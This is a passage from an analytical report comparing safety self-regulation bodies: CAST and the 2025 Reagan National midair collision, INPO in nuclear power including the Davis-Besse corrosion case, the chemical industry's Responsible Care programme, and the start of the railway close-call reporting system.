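CAST probably prevented some crashes, mainly by getting airlines to adopt known remedies sooner, but none of this evidence, including the 83 percent figure, isolates its effect. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, found that the sensitivity of aviation data and the lack of public data sets had limited open research on methods for analysing them. That finding concerned hazard detection, but the same obstacle would make it hard for outsiders to evaluate CAST. The FAA says that the pooled data system, ASIAS, has metrics for judging whether CAST's measures work. Publishing those results by type of hazard would help more than repeating the overall figure.

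### Why a clean record proves little

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the first decline, because accidents were still fairly common when it began. Chance is much harder to rule out once accidents are rare.

Suppose an industry averages one fatal accident every five years. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of having none in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the number expected in that period. Over five years m is 1, so the industry has about a 37 percent chance of having no fatal accidents even if nobody has done anything to improve safety. Over 15 years, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

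This matters for CAST's second goal, which was to cut fatality risk by another 50 percent between 2010 and 2025. In the same example, an industry that made no progress would average three fatal accidents in 15 years. One that halved its risk on the first day would average 1.5 and still have a 78 percent chance of at least one. A single fatal accident therefore could not show that the industry had missed the goal, and 15 years without one would be only weak evidence of success.

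When the FAA stated the second goal in 2016 and 2018, it gave no baseline or method for judging the result, so those statements are not enough to determine whether CAST met it. The answer could depend entirely on the method. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed everyone on board an airliner, which counts as one full accident in CAST's scoring. The result would look terrible if the FAA judged the goal by 2025 alone, but one crash might be compatible with a halving of risk if it averaged the years since 2010.

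When crashes are this rare, a safety body has to rely on near misses, and the pooled aviation data included many near misses of the kind that preceded this collision.

### The collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet operating for American Airlines was approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

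The helicopter was on Route 4, a published route along the river that crossed under the approach to the runway. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculated that a helicopter at that altitude over the riverbank would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The Black Hawk's instruments had also probably led its crew to think they were 100 feet lower than they were, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets, which was difficult at night against the city lights.

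CAST had no project on this route, though it had one on terrain warnings. But most of the organisations that could have recognised the danger belonged to CAST or contributed to ASIAS. The FAA had approved the route and ran the control tower. PSA contributed data to ASIAS, and its pilots' union sat on CAST. The Department of Defense also sat on CAST, but the Army, which is part of the department, did not take part in ASIAS.

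After the crash, investigators searched for earlier signs of danger near the airport. The NTSB found them in many separate systems, including these:

| Source | Events near the airport involving helicopters and aeroplanes | Who had ready access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
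| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reports | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Airline flight recorders | 78 automatic commands to avoid a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar data that ASIAS analysed after the crash | 85 encounters within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
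| An FAA system for measuring air traffic efficiency | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

These figures overlap because a pilot and a controller may have reported the same event, so adding them would be misleading. Two of the figures are 85 by coincidence.

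Some accounts made the warnings sound clearer than they were. Global News' *D.C. plane crash* (2025) reports that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy described the 85 radar encounters as cases where a few feet in the wrong direction could have caused the same accident. But aircraft 1,400 feet apart are not within a few feet of a collision. ASIAS counted 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. These made up only 1.6 percent of airline operations at the airport, and the radar data did not show whether the pilots were keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed.

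One standard measure even made Reagan National look safer than average. When two aircraft get dangerously close, the collision avoidance system on an airliner can command its crew to climb or descend. Reagan National had 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But the system suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent, because too many would be false alarms near the ground. The aircraft collided below that height, so anyone who ranked airports by this measure would have missed the danger.

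### Why the data did not lead to action

ASIAS had detected some risk around two bridges farther from the runway, where the jets were high enough for their collision-avoidance systems to issue commands. Closer to the runway, it should have been able to use a milder warning that only alerts pilots to nearby traffic, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record those warnings. ASIAS could also have used radar data on how close aircraft came to each other, but its analysts were not actively monitoring that data.

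The airline, PSA, reviewed ASIAS data every month, three to six months after submitting its own, but did not have the FAA's radar measurements. It did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The pilots' union told investigators that it had not known of a heightened risk either, and the controllers' union said its reviews of voluntary reports had not revealed one.

Helicopter operators often did not know they had been involved in a near miss. An airliner's warning goes to its own crew, so the pilot of a helicopter without the same equipment may not know there was a problem. One operator changed its procedures after investigators' work brought these events to its attention. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, although the Department of Defense required one, and an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it.

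The FAA's air traffic organisation had the most data and the most power to act. Between June 2022 and May 2025, one of its systems automatically selected 874 risky encounters near the airport for review. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on subjective judgement and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, but a helicopter on Route 4 could pass 75 feet below a jet without breaking any.

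People at the airport had recognised the danger without a database. After a near miss in 2013, the control tower set up a group to discuss helicopters. It identified several hotspots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter charts. According to the NTSB, the air traffic organisation resisted these efforts and they achieved little. In 2023 the FAA also refused a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026).

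Two routine checks might also have caught the problem. FAA managers were supposed to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of those reviews for Washington. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, called on the FAA to develop a way to exchange information with helicopter operators in the area. When the crash happened, the airport still had no formal process for sharing information about route traffic or conflicts.

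The FAA both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, which was part of the difficulty. It requires airlines to tell outside parties about hazards those parties could help to fix, but its own order on local air traffic hazards did not require staff to involve anyone outside the agency. The NTSB's Jana Price also listed fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the air traffic organisation's problems in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). Non-punitive reporting protects controllers who admit their own mistakes, but they also need protection when they report that their managers have approved a dangerous route.

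### Recommendations the FAA had already refused

The NTSB had for years recommended ways to prevent midair collisions, including ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's positions and displays them in the cockpit. The NTSB argued for it in 2008, and in 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require it at busy airports by 2020. Congress repealed that instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued a rule.

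In a simulation of the 2025 collision, the NTSB found that equipment using ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The crew's actual warning, "Traffic, traffic", came about 20 seconds before impact.

The NTSB also made narrower recommendations in 2021, covering air tours and other small commercial operators. The FAA replied in 2023 and again in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. Those recommendations would not have put the equipment on PSA's jet, but the 2012 instruction might have. Congress removed the requirement that mattered most, so the collision wasn't simply a case of the FAA ignoring the NTSB.

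The FAA's record on training is harder to defend. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB recommended that controllers study them as examples. Three companies that run control towers under contract agreed and changed their training. The FAA declined to add the two collisions to its own training. It replied that all its current controllers had completed a course in "threat and error management", a method of spotting risks before they grow, by the end of 2017.

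After the 2025 crash, investigators interviewed controllers at Reagan National and found that none of them knew the term or the ideas behind it. The FAA's records of course attendance evidently showed little about what controllers had learned. A joint safety body that tracks only whether members have completed an action could make the same mistake.

### Confidential data and outside scrutiny

Before the crash, the NTSB could not freely search ASIAS for dangers like this one. Under a 2012 agreement, it could request information only in connection with specific US airline accidents, and the ASIAS board had to approve each request. The NTSB also needed the board's approval to publish what it received. These limits help persuade airlines to share data, but they meant the country's main independent investigator could not request ASIAS data until an accident had happened.

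The public had also lost a source of information in 2021, when the FAA stopped adding reports to its public database of near midair collisions because of a software change. The FAA continued to collect the reports in an internal system.

The NTSB's remedy would keep the identities of people who report errors confidential but make the basic measurements public. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of where such encounters happen, and notify everyone involved in a near miss promptly, while the relevant data still exist. Radar records aircraft positions whether or not a pilot is willing to report an error, so publishing them should do little harm to voluntary reporting.

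### What changed afterwards

The FAA acted quickly once the crash had killed 67 people, immediately restricting helicopters around the airport. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB judged that the removal went further than it had asked.

The FAA also cut the airport's hourly arrival limit from 36 to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), which summarises a report by AeroTime. In March 2026 the agency stopped controllers around busy airports from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight. Controllers must now use radar to maintain set distances. This rule applies nationwide, so it could prevent collisions at airports that have not yet had one.

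The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, largely accepted the criticism. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, he told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had failed to act on data it already had. He said the agency was reorganising to remove barriers to sharing information and had created a single organisation for safety management.

Bedford's diagnosis is mostly right, but it leaves out some of what the NTSB found. The Army was not collecting flight data from its helicopters, many airliners did not record the most relevant warnings, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA* reports that Homendy complained at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the FAA still had not adopted a simple definition. Without a shared definition, analysts cannot easily compare airports or tell whether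 the new rules are working.

On 18 November 2026, the National Academies published a study of the Washington airspace that Congress had requested. The study committee found that the FAA had not consistently used safety information to identify emerging hazards or check whether its corrective actions worked, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The Army's risk assessment for the helicopter's flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard.

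The committee's chairman, James Bagian, said the weaknesses in managing risk existed "both prior to and since the accident". The committee made 25 recommendations, including that Congress require a public assessment of safety and capacity at Reagan National before allowing additional flights there.

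## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry bodies with and without sanctions

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team includes the regulator as a member, whereas US nuclear plant owners and chemical companies each set up a self-regulatory programme that excluded the regulator. Each industry acted after a disaster had turned the public against it. The two programmes differ greatly in the consequences for members that ignore them. A poor report from the nuclear body can damage a plant's standing with its insurer and regulator, while the chemical programme relied almost entirely on persuasion for about its first fifteen years.

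### How the nuclear industry's institute began

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Some of the manufacturer's engineers understood how serious the event could have been, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

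The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to make sure such warnings reached every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, judged safety practices before the accident appalling. The utilities were also losing public support for nuclear power, which fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article that recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies.

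INPO's members elect its board. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published INPO's account of its governance, the board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. Utility executives therefore oversee the organisation that inspects their plants. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO also has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, to bring in other views. The council cannot overrule the board.

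### Evaluations, grades and insurance

INPO relies mainly on peer evaluation. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site, watching crews operate the plant and maintain equipment. Because the team members have run reactors, they can recognise a sloppy shift handover that someone reading the plant's paperwork would miss.

The team reports to the plant's management, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO then shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly must face peers who know its grade and who could suffer if the plant has an accident.

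The plant owners' mutual insurance company also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Jack Devanney, a blogger who scorns the NRC and admires INPO, argues that a US plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it.

If a plant still does not improve, INPO can write to the owner's chief executive and then to its board. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning letter in January 1988, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

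INPO can also tell the regulator what it has found. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it had done so only twice in the two decades to 2000, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The threat of reporting can work even if INPO rarely uses it, and if INPO reported every weakness, plants would soon stop showing it their weaknesses.

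The NRC and INPO exchange information under formal agreements. In *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, William Dircks (1981) told the NRC's commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on collecting operating data and feeding the lessons back to plants. NSAC was a safety analysis centre that the utilities had set up. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) covers experience, information and data on safety and security, and leaves the NRC legally responsible for licensing and regulating plants. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluation of a plant, but INPO does not publish it.

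The NRC and INPO now work so closely that they jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), in which the US government describes its nuclear safety record to other countries. Their closeness avoids duplicated work, but it makes the NRC a less convincing judge of INPO's performance.

### From a plant event to a checked recommendation

In the early 1980s, US nuclear plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year. The NRC noted that screening them all would be expensive and demanding for any one utility, so INPO created a central screening system, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, which also took in reports from foreign plants. The NRC reviewed and endorsed the system, which INPO later renamed INPO Operating Experience (James Andersen, *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, 2010).

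The system works in five steps:

1. Plants report events, including failures that did no harm.
2. INPO's analysts pick out the few that could lead to something serious at another plant.
3. They work out the causes and send a report to all members. For the most important problems, the report contains numbered recommendations.
4. Each plant decides how the recommendations apply to its own equipment and procedures, and makes the changes.
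5. At the next evaluation, the visiting team checks whether the plant has made the changes and whether they work. If they do not, the recommendation stays open for that plant.

The last step is INPO's most useful addition to the aviation bodies' methods. The NTSB mostly judges a recommendation from the recipient's written reply, whereas an INPO evaluator can ask a mechanic to demonstrate the new procedure and find out whether he knows about it. But evaluators visit only every two years, and plants know in advance when they are coming.

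INPO now collects much more than event reports. Its data include the performance of individual components and systems, each plant's monthly power history and the number of events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO turns these data into indicators, and a station can look up its results online. A rise in pump failures, for example, can then prompt questions long before a pump fails at a dangerous moment.

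### Why one owner's accident threatens the rest

Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant can ruin the owners of all the others. After Three Mile Island, even a utility with a perfect record faced new regulations, frightened neighbours and nervous investors. The best-run company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the worst-run one operated. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which members develop shared standards and put pressure on those who fall short.

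The owners also share financial liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all US reactors must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, so a utility in Arizona could have to help pay for a mistake in Illinois.

Utilities in INPO's early years also had little to lose by sharing safety methods. Most were regional monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by teaching a company in Michigan how to avoid shutdowns. Chemical companies compete for the same customers, so a better process may be worth more to them if they keep it secret.

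If bad news about one plant hurts all the owners, as Rees argues, they have a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason to keep bad news quiet. His argument therefore explains both why the owners would inspect one another strictly and why they would not want anyone else to read the inspection reports.

### Whether INPO made nuclear power safer

US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one each in 2000. Over the same period, their output rose from under 60 percent of capacity to nearly 90 percent. The shutdown rate is a useful measure of safety because each shutdown means something has gone wrong and puts stress on the equipment. Output is a weaker measure, since an owner can raise it by postponing an inspection.

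No US power reactor has suffered a core meltdown since Three Mile Island, a period of some 4,500 reactor-years (about 100 reactors running for 45 years). If each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the industry would have had only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding one over that period. If the risk was one in 10,000, the chance was about 64 percent. The record therefore makes the higher risk implausible, but it does not establish whether INPO reduced a risk that was already low.

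Much else changed as well. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975, before INPO existed. The accident brought more regulations and greater enforcement, until a Republican Congress targeted the NRC in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran several plants and sold electricity at market prices. Every day of an unplanned shutdown cost those companies revenue, which gave them a new reason to keep equipment reliable.

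*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's lobbying organisation, attributes the improvement of the previous 20 years only partly to INPO. It also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong NRC, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the greatest risks.

Rees's interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how managers behaved. Plant managers could describe what they did differently after an evaluation, and INPO's methods gave them clear reasons to change. But no one can compare INPO's members with similar non-members, because every US utility with a reactor joined. INPO could instead publish its old grades to let researchers test whether poorly graded plants later had dangerous events more often. If they did not, the grades would be measuring the wrong things.

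### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning went unheeded in 1977, had a much worse problem in 2002. That March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The corrosion had been growing for years. Acid had formed visible deposits on the lid, and rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters inside the building. In 1988 the NRC had already told owners of this type of reactor to have a programme for finding and preventing boric acid corrosion. Davis-Besse had one, but its staff had not cleaned and inspected the whole lid. INPO's evaluators visited the plant while the hole was growing and did not get the owner to deal with it.

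The regulator missed it too, and the plant looked good on the NRC's performance indicators. In 2001 the NRC became worried about cracked nozzles at similar reactors and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked for more time, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed in large part to spare the company expense. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

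One near-disaster among about 100 reactors does not show that INPO was ineffective, since there might have been several without it. But INPO and the NRC were supposed to be separate safeguards, and both depended on what the same staff chose to inspect and report, so both failed when the staff stopped looking closely at the lid.

### The price of confidentiality

INPO promises confidentiality, as the aviation programmes do, so that people will speak openly. Confidentiality probably also makes the grades harsher, because INPO can fail a plant without starting a public campaign to close it.

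Keeping INPO's reports confidential leaves people who live near the plants with less information about their safety. Tom Walsh, co-chair of the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and had eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. His group wanted to know how many INPO reports existed on the local utility's operations, and wanted the NRC to consider their contents before letting the plant restart.

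Another campaign group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. The public therefore cannot check whether INPO saw a problem years before an accident, or whether the NRC read about it and did nothing.

This would matter less if the regulator independently checked everything important. In the 1990s POGO, a campaign group that investigates the federal government, reported that the NRC had not yet verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made. POGO is a critic of the agency, and the operators may have made the improvements properly. But residents could not see INPO's inspections, so they relied on the NRC to carry out its own.

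INPO could publish its grades and the status of its main recommendations after, say, five years, while keeping interviews and the names of individuals secret. Plants might become somewhat less open with evaluators, but outsiders could see which owners were slow to act, which is often all they need to know.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the US fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to polls that King and Lenox cite. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb, records that Jean Bélanger, head of the Canadian producers' association, warned in 1991 that a mistake by a paint or plating company would produce headlines about chemicals in general.

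Canada's chemical trade association introduced a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1986. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it soon afterwards and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds them only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. Companies can often benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining, so an association that adds costly duties risks losing members.

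Responsible Care originally had six codes, covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, products, and relations with the local community. Together they listed more than 100 management practices. They specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

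Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently violated the code, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because competition law often restricts how far rival companies may punish one another.

Campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested whether members were following the code, which required them to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 they called 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. When they repeated the survey in 1998, just a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes both surveys.

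### Members compared with non-members

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not include most companies in its industry, so economists could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox published the first major comparison in 2000. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, to study 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

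King and Lenox weighted each emission by the inverse of the amount at which the law requires companies to report a spill, because some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others. The reporting threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second.

They then calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year:

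relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Suppose a plant's expected emissions fall from 100 to 92 in one year because its whole branch is getting cleaner. If its actual emissions fall from 100 to 95, its relative emissions rise from 0 to 3, even though it pollutes less than before.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. This is a poor result for the programme because members had more easy improvements available, and dirty firms in general improved faster than clean ones.

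King and Lenox also used a stricter method that compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. With this method, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so there were few cases to compare. Together, the two results provide no evidence that Responsible Care helped members cut pollution, and only uncertain evidence that it made their performance worse.

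The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions during the study, and progress sped up after 1989. Members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not joined. That would be a benefit, but a comparison of members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

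Sources differ on when the programme began, which makes the before-and-after comparison less certain. King and Lenox date it to October 1989 and treat 1987 to 1989 as the years before it. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the trade association, gives the adoption date as 31 October 1988. If she is right, the programme had already begun by 1989, the last of the three "before" years.

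### More pollution but fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reported a worse result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with a similar non-member. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals between three and four years of decline at that rate.

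They accounted for companies choosing whether to join by looking for influences on membership that should not affect the plant being studied. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Only the Louisiana plant's membership has changed, so a change in its pollution may show the programme's effect.

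The method assumes that a company's plants don't learn from one another, so it fails if Dow's engineers use in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey. The economists ran statistical checks on this assumption, but it is doubtful in a company-wide programme for sharing good practice.

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. The study covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

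Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also gives the rates behind this estimate. The figures below are accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members, estimated with programme | Members, estimated without programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
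| Process safety or code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, so the claim that the programme worked depends on the last column, which estimates how many accidents members would have had if they had stayed out. It is reasonable to expect some difference, since members' plants may have been larger or more dangerous, but the model implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members.

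The figures in the last column also cannot all be right, because they show 6.70 process safety and code-related accidents but only 4.31 accidents in total. The economists estimated each row separately, and the sample contained only 304 accidents, so large errors are unsurprising. The overall effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

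A simpler method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. That would be a reduction of about 29 percent from the rate members would have had without joining, estimated by adding the 0.66 to their recorded rate. I am more inclined to believe this figure than the 69 percent, although matching cannot correct for differences that the database does not record.

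Even a smaller benefit could be worth a lot of money. At $26 million of property damage per accident, the economists valued the avoided losses at $180 million to $800 million a year. Their estimate counts all 1,037 member plants that ever appeared in the data, but only about 570 appeared in an average year, so the savings may be little more than half as large.

The findings on accidents and pollution can both be right. A company that prevents an explosion keeps its plant, pays less in compensation and may pay less for insurance. Managers can often reduce accidents by being more attentive, and workers want to help because their own lives are at risk. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals in the federal database were unregulated, so a company might spend millions to reduce them and gain nothing.

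Responsible Care gave managers more reason to focus on safety. Chief executives signed safety reports, answered to other executives at regional meetings and had their plants audit themselves. These measures may be enough to get a company to do something already in its interest, but are unlikely to be enough when it would lose money by complying.

### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association had concluded that its Responsible Care programme needed independent oversight. According to Phillips, only 25 percent of the programme still went beyond what the law required, down from 87 percent in 1988, and performance had levelled off in some areas. Voluntary peer review had existed since the 1990s, but only a little over 60 percent of members had taken part.

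Members argued over whether to let in outside auditors. Some objected to the cost during an economic downturn, and others feared that the programme would turn into paperwork. The association still made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Every member had to have its headquarters and a selection of its plants audited by the end of 2007, and then renew its certificate every three years.

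Auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. They did not certify that its pollution or accident rate was low. A company could pass even if its goals were modest.

Economists tested the change by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

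Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. The pollution study is less likely to have missed one, since plants report emissions every year. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because the law already covered most of what the auditors checked.

Li and colleagues (2014) also looked at whether membership itself still reduced accidents. Using a method similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's on data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant benefit. The programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or non-members may have caught up. An imprecise model may also have produced part of the benefit found earlier.

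The American Chemistry Council continues to report progress. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process safety event. These figures come from the trade association that runs the programme and include no comparison with non-members, so they do not show whether Responsible Care has worked.

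### Sanctions and a regulator in the background

Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to act against a plant that defied INPO. King and Lenox conclude from the contrast with Responsible Care that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from informed outsiders. Outsiders have less reason to protect a member than fellow members do, but they need enough information to tell good performers from bad ones.

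Chemical companies also had regulators. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a standard for preventing major chemical accidents. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that Responsible Care had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress ordered under the Clean Air Act. But Responsible Care was not linked to those regulators, so a plant that did badly in its self-assessment had little reason to fear that the result would lead to an inspection.

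The certification studies show that a fully independent auditor can check a company's management system and still have no effect on its emissions. INPO's evaluators are less independent, since they work for the industry, but they watch the work itself and their findings can cost the owner money. On this evidence I would prefer a strict inspection by industry colleagues, with consequences, to an independent inspection of the management system.

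Sanctions are only one of several differences between the two industries. INPO had a few dozen member companies in its early years. Most did not compete with one another, and all would have to help pay for a catastrophe at any plant. The chemical association had around 180 members, many of them rivals, in an industry with well over a thousand firms. Any of these differences might explain why INPO appears to have done better, and two cases are too few to tell which ones do.

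The comparison may also be unfair to the chemical industry, because economists tested Responsible Care more strictly. They compared its members with companies outside it, and the wider industry's apparent success in halving its toxic emissions over ten years then looked smaller. No one has tested INPO this way, and its reputation is based on interviews and on trends that began when much else was changing.

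## Railway close-call reporting: workers, managers and the regulator at one table

Company executives oversaw both INPO and Responsible Care, and pilots have a say on CAST only through their national unions. Some US railways have tried a more local approach, in which a conductor, a manager from the same railway and a federal inspector meet to work out why one of the conductor's colleagues nearly caused an accident.

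The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, set up and pays for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). In 2002, its staff had noticed that accidents caused by human error had barely fallen in ten years. The agency's database recorded what had happened in each accident but not why, and the people who knew had good reasons to keep quiet. Railways traditionally punished workers who broke safety rules. Under a 1908 law, an injured railway worker must also prove that the company was negligent to receive compensation, and the amount depends on how blame is divided between them. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) points out that this gives both sides a strong financial motive to blame each other.

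Nineteen railways and five unions attended a workshop on the idea in April 2003. Negotiating a model agreement took two more years, and the first railway did not join until February 2007.

### Who may report and what the promise covers

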